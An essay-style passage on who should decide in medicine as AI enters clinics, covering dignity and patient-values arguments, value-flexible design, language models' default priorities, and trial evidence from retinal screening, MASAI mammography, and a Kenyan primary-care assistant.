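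Practical judgement also includes knowing when to break a rule. Verdicchio and Perin cite the first COVID-19 diagnoses in northern Italy in early 2020, which were possible only because doctors went against the medical guidelines of the time. A system that always followed those guidelines would have missed those cases. But we can't infer from one success how often doctors are right to break the rules, and patients also suffer when doctors depart from guidelines for bad reasons.

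Omeljančiuk and colleagues claim that larger data sets will not give AI this ability, because clinical judgement depends more on context than on statistics. This conclusion seems hasty. Software can ask a patient whether anyone at home depends on him and spend 40 minutes on the answer, while a doctor with ten minutes per patient may never hear about his wife. Researchers could test, at least in part, whether a system notices what matters in someone's life. The claim that it cannot *care* about what it notices is easier to defend, but belongs to the argument about moral agency.

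They are more convincing on how a doctor should use an accurate tool. They write that if evidence shows the tool reduces errors, a doctor who refuses to use it without good reason is failing in her profession. But her duty is to consult the tool rather than defer to it, because a tool that is accurate across a population can still make a recommendation that doesn't suit a particular patient. How well doctors do this in practice is a separate question. They also reject the idea that doctors should defer because they are tired or biased, since the same weaknesses make doctors likely to accept a machine's mistakes.

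This argument applies to some routine care too. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, who spoke for the family physicians at the AMA meeting, objected to treating refills for conditions such as depression as mere administrative transactions. A request for more antidepressants may be a patient's only contact with a clinic for months, and a doctor who phoned the patient might hear that he was getting worse. But a doctor who approves the refill from a list, without phoning, has no more information about the patient's life than the software has.

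### Dignity

Someone could find it degrading for a machine to decide a person's fate, even if the machine is accurate, honest about its limits and good at eliciting what patients want. Omeljančiuk and colleagues base this objection on Kant's principle that people must never treat anyone merely as a means, and on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the face of a suffering person makes a direct demand on whoever sees it. An algorithm can process signs of pain but cannot recognise pain as a call for help. They suggest that handing the relationship with a patient over to an algorithm could be a form of neglect, because the patient has nobody to whom she can entrust her vulnerability.

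*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education, states that decisions about a patient's treatment must always remain with a human person. The Catholic Church holds that people have dignity because God created them in his image, so their worth does not depend on their abilities. On this view, a machine would gain no moral standing by outperforming every doctor. The note also warns that replacing the people who care for the sick with machines could make illness lonelier.

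The dignity argument is strongest when the news is bad. Few people would feel insulted if software renewed their blood-pressure tablets, but many would if it told them it had ended their cancer treatment. But some patients may find it less humiliating to describe a sexual problem to a machine than to a doctor they will see around town, and waiting a month to see a doctor can also be degrading.

If dignity gives each patient a claim to human attention, it seems natural to let her decide when to exercise that claim. The WMA takes roughly this approach, saying that patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI-mediated care and ask for a purely human assessment. A right to a human decision would protect patients who want one without forcing it on those who don't. The Vatican's position, by contrast, forbids delegating the decision to AI whatever the patient prefers. Someone who does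 not share its religious premise would need another reason to override a competent adult who prefers the machine.

Patients would also have to be able to afford to use the right. Knight warned the AMA that companies might deploy AI disproportionately in poor communities, leaving vulnerable patients with algorithmic care while others saw a doctor. *Antiqua et Nova* raises nearly the opposite fear, that the rich will have advanced AI tools while others struggle to get basic care. The first could happen if AI is merely cheaper than a doctor, and the second if it provides better care.

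### What the public thinks

People showed a marked aversion to machine decisions before today's language models existed. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies using hypothetical cases in medicine, law, driving and war. Participants were less willing to let a machine decide than to let a person decide, even when the decision turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role was one of the more promising ways to reduce the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

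In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered more than 200 students a free stress assessment, which a doctor would carry out for one group and a computer for the other. Both groups heard that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with 26% when it was a computer. The researchers' later studies suggested that people expected a machine to overlook what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

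Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed about 13,800 patients in 43 countries. Most viewed medical AI favourably, but about 73% preferred physician-led decisions even if these were slightly less accurate. But they answered in 2023, when few could have had much experience of AI in their own care. Wagner describes an experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who randomly assigned patients to scenarios with a doctor, a doctor assisted by AI, or AI alone. Those in the AI-only group reported less trust, less satisfaction and less willingness to return.

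These findings matter for policy because a safe service does little good if patients avoid it. They are weaker evidence about who *should* decide. Bigman and Gray's participants seem to have held a version of the agency argument, but the argument's popularity does not fill the gap in its reasoning. The students' choices also count against a universal rule, because about a quarter of those offered the computer accepted it.

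### Whether medicine's morality could change

Attitudes may change as patients get used to AI, and doctors' duties may too. In the preprint *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) examine this possibility for agentic AI, by which they mean networks of AI programs that divide up a complex goal and act on it with limited supervision. They ask how such systems might alter moral standards themselves, much as mechanical ventilation altered people's understanding of death.

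Ranisch and Salloch describe how AI agents could change decisions, relationships and perceptions in medicine. Once a system diagnoses better than doctors do, a doctor who doesn't use it may seem negligent. Several AI agents could join the relationship between patient and doctor, and the doctor would be expected to explain and vouch for what they did. Patients who find a chatbot more empathetic than their doctor may start to think of empathy as a technique. Ranisch and Salloch present these as plausible developments rather than predictions, since few agentic systems have yet reached clinics.

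Ranisch and Salloch also differ from Omeljančiuk and colleagues in how they read Pellegrino's description of medicine as a "healing relationship". Ranisch and Salloch suggest that trust, confidentiality and shared decisions may get their moral force from helping to heal people. On that reading, a mixed group of clinicians and AI systems that healed patients equally well or better might be acceptable, even without the familiar relationship. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that medicine's duties come from the encounter between two people, so no improvement in results could replace it. Much of the disagreement about human authority is over whether that relationship is a means to the patient's good or part of it. The answer may vary with the illness, since a person with a bladder infection mostly wants it gone, while a dying person may want company as much as treatment.

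Wagner sees a danger in letting practice settle the question. Patients who get used to automated reassurance may come to expect only that someone followed the correct procedure. A survey ten years from now might then find them satisfied without showing whether the new care was as good as the old or whether people had forgotten what to ask for. Ranisch and Salloch recommend introducing agentic AI gradually and favouring designs that can be reversed. Reversal would require doctors who can still do the work, so the WMA wants clinicians to keep practising the skills they delegate.

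## The case for letting the patient's values decide

A patient can object to her doctor's priorities as much as to a machine's. People who base authority on the patient's values hold that neither a doctor nor software has the right to rank outcomes for a competent adult. On this view, the patient should decide how much illness to accept for another month of life, because she will live through it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) state the premise in *Automation complacency*: "Healthcare decision making belongs to patients."

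Machine paternalism is an old complaint about doctors applied to software. A paternalistic doctor thinks he already knows what is good for a patient, so he doesn't ask about her priorities. Software can unintentionally have the same effect if its designers choose one goal for every patient and nobody tells the patients.

### The argument over Watson for Oncology

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall criticized Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. As she described it, the system sorted a patient's options into green, amber and red groups and ordered them by survival statistics. She objected that this ranking put longer life first for every patient, although some patients with a terminal illness prefer comfort to more chemotherapy. She also objected that nothing in the list showed it depended on a value, so doctors and patients might take it for the correct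 answer. Patients could still discuss the list with their doctors, but they would be reacting to an order that someone else had set.

Suppose treatment A would give a woman 24 months to live, but side effects would make her badly ill for 10 of them. Treatment B would give her 18 months, with only one month of bad illness. If a month of illness is worth a fraction w of a good month to her, A is worth 14 + 10w good months and B is worth 17 + w. A is therefore better for her only if w is more than one third. Ranking the treatments by survival alone amounts to setting w at 1, so A always comes first.

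McDougall's remedy was value-flexible design, in which the system uses each patient's priorities to produce the ranking. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues describe several ways to measure such priorities. One is the time trade-off, which here would mean asking the woman how many healthy months she would accept in place of the ten months of illness. If she said five, w would be 0.5 and A would rank first, but if she said two, B would.

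Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* objected to McDougall's argument partly on the grounds that Watson used machine learning and did not count as AI. This makes little difference here, since Watson would have ranked treatments by survival under either name. Di Nucci also argued that machine learning could take account of patients' varied preferences better than overworked oncologists can. This is nearly McDougall's own proposal, and she replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities in these systems as well as risks.

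Di Nucci's third objection, which is more serious, is that Watson gave advice and the doctor and patient still made the decision. Doctors have always been able to sway patients by how they present the options, so it seems unfair to start worrying only when software does it. The comparison is reasonable, and many ordinary consultations would also fail McDougall's standard. But advice can acquire de facto authority. Janhonen and colleagues argue that "decision support" becomes decision substitution when a recommendation is too complex for anyone to assess in the time a clinic allows.

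Finally, Di Nucci worried that McDougall's remedy might make the software's advice opaque and no longer purely medical, because it would mix a patient's preferences into the calculations. The woman's doctor might not be able to tell whether the software ranked B first because it works better or because she had said she hated hospitals. Decision analysis, which Yu and colleagues recommend as a guide for medical AI, reduces this problem by keeping the probabilities of outcomes separate from the values people attach to them. The software could show the expected months for A and B, then the ranking and the value of w used to produce it, and let the woman change w to see whether the order changed.

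### How a prediction becomes a recommendation

Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions would be most useful if advice could be free of values. A probability alone is nearly value-free, but a recommendation to treat depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as does the cut-off for renewing lisinopril.

Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is greater than H / (H + B), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not.

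Suppose the software estimates that two patients each have a risk of 0.3. The first thinks the benefit of treatment would be four times as large as the harm, so her threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and she should accept treatment. The second weighs them equally, so her threshold is 0.5 and she should decline. Neither has misunderstood the prediction. If a programmer set the cut-off at 0.25, the software will recommend treatment to both, as if each thought the benefit three times as large as the harm.

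More accurate predictions would leave less room for this kind of disagreement. If a better test put the risk at 0.95, only a patient who thought the harm more than 19 times as large as the benefit would have reason to decline. This is a fair point in favor of giving authority to the best predictor. But even if the diagnosis were certain, the patient would still have to judge how large the benefit is.

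Value judgments can also affect a test result before anyone sets a cut-off. Yu and colleagues give the example of the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function calculated from a blood test. Doctors use it to set drug doses and judge who is eligible for a kidney transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals began to object that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy with fairness. Someone had to decide how much each mattered, and a patient could not have seen that judgment in her test result.

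### The priorities of language models

A general-purpose language model also has default priorities that no patient chose. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured these priorities using 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favoured different values. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. Each of 12 models answered every dilemma ten times, and each of 25 American physicians answered every dilemma once. The study used these answers to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to four principles: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm and being fair.

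The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Eight models' priorities fell within the range of nearly all the individual physicians. The other four, which included GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

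These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on the researchers' judgement of which principles each option served. When other physicians relabelled the cases, mostly the same models remained furthest from the panel, but only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four principles. The panel was also a convenience sample, mainly from academic medical centres, and OpenAI partly funded the research. For anyone who thinks the patient's values should decide, the larger limitation is that the panel contained only doctors, so a model that matched it perfectly might still have the wrong priorities for a particular patient.

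Models' default priorities would matter less if the models adjusted them when patients said what they wanted. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on one cancer case and one heart case, with and without statements of the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations an average of 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, about 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift (the paper's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own index). Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not increase the shift.

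Two cases and self-rated scores are not enough to show how these models treat patients in general. It is also unclear how much the recommendations should have changed, since a plan that is already gentle needn't change for a patient who wants gentle treatment. But Basu's results are a good reason not to treat a model's mention of a patient's values as evidence that those values affected its advice. A doctor could check by asking the model again with the opposite preference. If the recommendation stayed the same, the patient's preference probably didn't affect it.

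The ability to change a model's priorities also carries risks. Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the same short 14-year-old boy, a possible candidate for growth hormone, from the viewpoints of his doctor, his insurance company and his parents. According to Basu, the model's assessments of risk and benefit differed by viewpoint. A hospital or insurer could therefore instruct a model to promote the institution's priorities, and the patient might never see the instruction.

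Researchers led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard have proposed labels that would disclose the values in clinical AI tools, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The label would show how a system behaved on a library of value-laden cases. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* points out that a model's answers might match the views of most insurers but conflict with those of most patients. Such a label could help a hospital choose a system but would be less useful to a patient with unusual priorities.

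### Rights to know, refuse and contest

Hospitals may keep using systems with fixed values, so some philosophers want patients to have rights that protect them however the software is designed. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning, and a right to contest the results. Patients could not use either right unless they also had a right to know that AI was involved.

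To respect the right to know, a clinic would need a list of its AI tools and what each one does, and staff would have to tell the patient before she made her decision. Doctors who don't know which AI tools their practice offers, like some in the AMA's survey, could not reliably do this. To address McDougall's complaint about hidden values, staff would also have to tell the patient the system's goal. A cancer patient told only that her clinic used AI would not have known that Watson ranked her treatments by survival.

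One objection to disclosing AI use is that doctors don't announce every equation or textbook they use, and patients would soon ignore a notice about each piece of software. A reasonable limit would be to disclose only AI that could affect the patient's choice, such as a program that ranks treatments but not one that formats the appointment letter.

Ploug and Holm gave three grounds for the right to refuse. Doctors help patients form and act on their values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may reasonably worry about how AI will change health care and society. The third ground would apply even if the patient expected the software to work well for her. The same right might let a couple opt out of AI embryo ranking.

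A clinic that let patients refuse AI would need staff who could do the work without it, at prices and with waiting times that patients could manage. If the wait for a human reading of a scan were three months, few people with a suspected tumour could risk refusing the AI. A right to refuse would answer the objections based on trust and dignity. It would do less to prevent paternalism, since the doctor who takes over may have fixed priorities of his own. Refusing AI might also lead to worse care, but competent adults may already refuse treatments that would help them.

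To contest a result, a patient would need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how the clinic divided the work between software and staff. Ploug and Holm consider this less demanding than some proposed requirements to explain an AI system's reasoning. The clinic would also need someone with the time and power to change the result, preferably before it took effect. Some laws already give people limited rights against automated decisions.

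Janhonen and colleagues describe a case in which such a right could help. An algorithm might find that a patient who can't walk on level ground is fit to go home for physiotherapy, with no record that she lives up several flights of stairs. She could supply the missing fact without understanding how the algorithm works, so the right to contest is a fairly good answer to worries about opacity. She could also object that the facts were right but the goal was wrong, for instance if the system had favoured the cheapest discharge plan. However, the right would be least helpful to patients who are too ill or frightened to argue.

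These rights protect a patient's authority over her own care. That authority doesn't extend to what other people need, so her values can settle whether a transplant is worth the risks to her, but not whether she should get a donated kidney before someone else.

### When the conversation shapes the values

McDougall's proposal works best for patients who already know what they want. Many people have no settled view on how much nausea they would accept for another month of life, because they have never had to think about it. They form their preferences while talking to a doctor or, increasingly, to software.

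A value-flexible system has to ask patients questions, and how it words them can affect the answers. Yu and colleagues warn that the standard methods of measuring patients' values are sensitive to framing. A woman might accept an operation after hearing that 90 patients in 100 survive it, but hesitate if she heard that ten die. A system could also influence her by what it asked first or by responding more sympathetically to some answers. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, whom Basu quotes, warn that language models might end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies".

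Testing whether a system respects autonomy is hard. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggests measuring value-congruence, or how well patients' choices match their values. Researchers could give some patients a fixed ranking of treatments and others a value-flexible one, then compare the results. But a persuasive system could score well by changing the patients' values. If it convinced patients that long life mattered most and then recommended the treatment with the longest survival, their choices would match their values.

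A better study would record patients' priorities before they used the system, and have an independent interviewer ask about them again some weeks later. Even then, a change would not prove manipulation, because good doctors also change patients' minds, for example by describing daily life with a colostomy bag. It seems to matter whether the patient would still accept the influence if she knew about it. She would probably be glad to have learned about the bag, but not to find that the order of the questions had led her to choose surgery.

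### Patients who want someone else to decide

A patient who has just heard that she has cancer may ask her doctor to do whatever he thinks best. It would be rather paternalistic to insist that she first fill in a questionnaire about how bad she would find a month of nausea. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that respect for autonomy should not put the whole burden of a complicated decision on the patient. She therefore defends ranked lists of treatments. A patient given four unranked treatments might have to compare six pairs, and that effort could make her less able to choose for herself.

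Gerdes suggests that the ranking could reflect what a rational agent would consider in their best interest. But two rational people could disagree about whether treatment A's extra six months of life are worth nine more months of illness, so there may be no single ranking for the software to find. The software could instead reduce the burden by asking only questions whose answers might change the recommendation. To choose between A and B, the woman needs to say only whether a month of illness is worth more or less than a third of a good month. If B offered longer survival as well as less illness, the software would not need to ask her this.

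Some patients would not want to answer even one question, and respecting their authority plausibly includes letting them hand the decision over. A doctor who has known such a patient for years can use what he remembers of her, while software with no information about her priorities will use its defaults. In Basu's test, the defaults of two companies' models differed by 1.5 points out of five. Before she leaves the decision to software, someone should at least tell her which outcome its defaults favour and that she can take the decision back.

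## Whether AI decides better than clinicians

Emanuel and his co-authors claim that AI alone already matches or beats physicians at some tasks, and that physicians who correct a system that outperforms them tend to make its results worse. Testing these claims requires comparing clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians using AI.

Few studies compare clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians using AI, and the newest evidence favours different arrangements for different tasks. AI alone is good enough to pick out which diabetic patients need an eye specialist. For reading mammograms, the evidence favours radiologists using AI. In primary care, AI helps clinicians write better notes and treatment plans, but researchers have not yet shown that patients recover more often.

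### Screening for diabetic eye disease

AI has worked alone longest in screening for diabetic retinopathy. A clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and software either refers her to an eye specialist or tells her to come back in a year. No physician interprets the photographs first. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the software identifies who needs a referral but does not give a final diagnosis.

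*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours' training. For comparison, expert photographers took more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre graded for the disease. Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR flagged 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form. The FDA then authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

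The trial had no comparison group examined by ophthalmologists. Abràmoff and colleagues, whose team had ties to the system's maker, cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, but those studies involved different patients. A nearly identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images, about ten points higher than IDx-DR reached in the clinics. IDx-DR tests for only one disease. It did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an ophthalmologist might have noticed.

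In 2025, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, compared AI with people more directly. It tested eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 past screening visits in north-east London. For proliferative retinopathy, the most serious kind, the systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases. The first human graders marked 95.8% of these cases for referral and noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4%. The comparison somewhat favoured the human graders, because a second grader checked only 10% of the images that the first had called clear. Only eight of the 25 invited companies took part, though, and those with weaker systems may have declined.

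The systems differed much more in how they traded missed cases against false alarms. NEC's system flagged 98.7% of the patients who needed referral, but would have sent 147,957 visits to a human grader. MONA's flagged 84.2% and would have sent only 45,860. Of the 24,479 visits that involved disease needing referral, MONA's system would have missed about 3,900 and NEC's about 300. NEC's would therefore require about 29 extra human gradings for each extra case found, and nearly all the extra cases would be milder disease with damage near the centre of the retina. Whether the extra grading is worthwhile depends on how many graders the service has and how much harm a late referral does.

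AI alone also seems to help more patients get checked for diabetic retinopathy. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) followed 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics, some referred by their usual clinician and others by AI. After adjusting for differences between the patients, it found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. That study was not randomised. In the randomised ACCESS trial, AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

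The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* quotes the Johns Hopkins researchers as warning that eye screening will not improve outcomes across the population unless patients can get treatment afterwards.

### Reading mammograms

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with the software marking suspicious areas for them.

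Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a better test than the number of cancers detected, because a programme can raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

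There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

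The rise in sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, is hard to interpret. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives MASAI's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the remaining 1.2 may be tumours that would have surfaced later and are better treated now, or they may include some that would never have caused problems. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but confirming it would require data on deaths, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that no trial has yet reported any.

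MASAI is good evidence that a radiologist with AI is preferable to two without it, particularly as AI support cut the reading work by 44%. It is not evidence for using AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* likewise concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. In MASAI, however, the software decided without review which women's mammograms a second radiologist would read.

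### Diagnosis and treatment in written cases

The trials that come closest to comparing doctors alone, AI alone and doctors using AI relied on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group a doctor was in. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times.

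The same team's *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) gave 92 doctors up to five cases each about what to do next for a patient, such as how to follow up a lump in the lung. Expert panels wrote the scoring guides.

| Average score | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (mean) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

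The management scores look low because the scoring guides listed far more points than anyone was likely to make, so 43% is not a failing mark.

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors, and having GPT-4 available hardly helped them. This seems to fit Emanuel's claim that doctors make a better system's results worse, although the doctors in the trial were not reviewing GPT-4's answers. They typed in their own questions, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once before, whereas GPT-4 alone worked from instructions that the researchers had refined. The gap may therefore partly reflect how well people used the chatbot, which training or better software could change.

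The small number of doctors also leaves the results uncertain. Doctors with GPT-4 scored an estimated two percentage points higher than doctors without it, but the plausible range ran from four points lower to eight points higher, so the trial does not rule out that the chatbot made a difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

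The management trial gives Emanuel's claim less support. Doctors with GPT-4 did clearly better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors made its performance worse. However, the graders gave points for good suggestions without deducting any for bad ones. GPT-4 tends to write longer answers than doctors, so some of the improvement may have come from length.

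Newer models would probably score higher on both sets of cases. But such cases can't test whether a model can do a doctor's whole job, because someone else has already done part of it. A written case might begin with a 58-year-old man who has had black stools for three days, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The real patient may have complained only of tiredness and mentioned his stools only when a doctor asked. Goh and colleagues warn against taking their results as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight, since clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case.

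Information about a patient also arrives gradually, as test results come back and symptoms change. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models do not reliably revise their assessments as the evidence about a patient changes. A test that supplies all the facts at once would not reveal this weakness.

### Language models in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officers could ignore the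 advice.

The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them three and 14 days later. They counted treatment as having failed if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or had suffered harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI group, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

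A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was ambitious when 98% of patients recovered without trouble anyway. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The officers' notes did improve. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that an improvement in notes is easier to trace to the AI than an improvement in survival, which matters more to patients but depends on many other things. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of a similar assistant in the same network of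 clinics, also found no significant difference in the outcomes patients reported.

Perhaps the assistant would have helped more if the officers had followed its advice more often. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had given a red warning. The panel rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. These figures support Emanuel's second claim better than Goh's trials do, because the clinicians were responding to specific advice about real patients.

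However, the panel found about 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate. The assistant also worked from notes by an officer who had questioned and examined the patient, whereas an AI working alone would have had to gather those facts itself. The trial therefore cannot show how patients would have fared with AI alone.

A review of an earlier deployment at these clinics gives a mixed picture of what the human check achieved. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians examined 1,469 records and found harmful advice from the assistant in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, so the clinicians had stopped fewer than half. In another 118 records, changes made after the assistant's advice fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes. If the errors were about equally serious, the combination did more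 good than harm, but the review does not show that they were. (Automation bias may explain some of the harmful advice that got through.)

Wider reviews have not yet established whether patients benefit. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that only five of its 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe the effects on patients as still uncertain. The evidence from primary care so far favours a clinician with AI over a clinician alone for producing better notes and plans, but it gives little reason to prefer AI alone.

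### What an accuracy figure can hide

Many claims about clinical AI, including those made for Utah's renewal software, rest on how often it agrees with doctors. Suppose doctors are right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the software agrees with them in 960. The software could be right in as few as 860 cases, if the doctors were right in all 40 disagreements, or as many as 940, if the software was right in all of them. Software with a 96% agreement rate could therefore be more or less accurate than the doctors, and in this example both were wrong in at least 60 cases. In general, if doctors are right in a share d of cases and the software agrees with them in a share a, its accuracy could be anywhere from d − (1 − a) to d + (1 − a), provided doctors err at least as often as the two disagree.

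This problem is milder in studies that use a stronger reference than one doctor's opinion. In the London study, the final human grade counted as the truth, so if a system detected disease that every grader had missed, the researchers would have recorded a false alarm. The choice of reference can also greatly change the result. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, when version 2.0 of IDx-DR was tested on images from the same group of Dutch patients, its sensitivity was 91% under one standard for grading retinopathy and 68% under another.

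A system that does well on average can also do poorly for some patients. DRISTi, one of the London systems, flagged 87.2% of the patients who needed referral, but 91.0% of those who were White and 83.9% of those who were Black. MONA's system caught 84.2% overall but only 76.2% among people aged 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues found that these gaps came mainly from milder disease, and that the systems were largely consistent across ethnic groups for the most serious kinds. Human graders also did worse with older patients. They referred 97.7% of cases of active proliferative disease among people aged 30 to 44, but 91.7% among those aged 75 or over. A fair test would therefore compare AI and clinicians within each group of patients, since a gap in the software's results might be smaller than the same gap in the clinicians' results.

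Even a good trial is evidence about a particular version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but it did no better with interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A hospital that installed version 2.1 would send a different set of women for a second reading than MASAI did, so it could not assume it would get MASAI's results. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than theirs and advise readers to treat their findings as a benchmark for one point in time.

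Hospitals can fairly easily test each new version of software that reads mammograms or retinal photographs by running it on old images before using it. This check is less informative for software that interviews patients, because a new version may ask different questions, and nobody knows how earlier patients would have answered them.

### When people disagree about the goal

All these measures assume there is a right answer to compare with. Whether a retina has new, fragile blood vessels does not depend on the patient's wishes, and nearly everyone who has them wants to see a specialist. For such a task, a fair trial can show which arrangement is best.

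Goh and colleagues chose their management cases because doctors often have no single right answer about what to do next. They describe a patient with a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of her lung and a high chance that it is cancer. An immediate biopsy might be best if she is in hospital and unlikely to come back, whereas a scheduled one would do if the clinic can make sure she returns. A scan might suit a patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging might suit one who does not have long to live.

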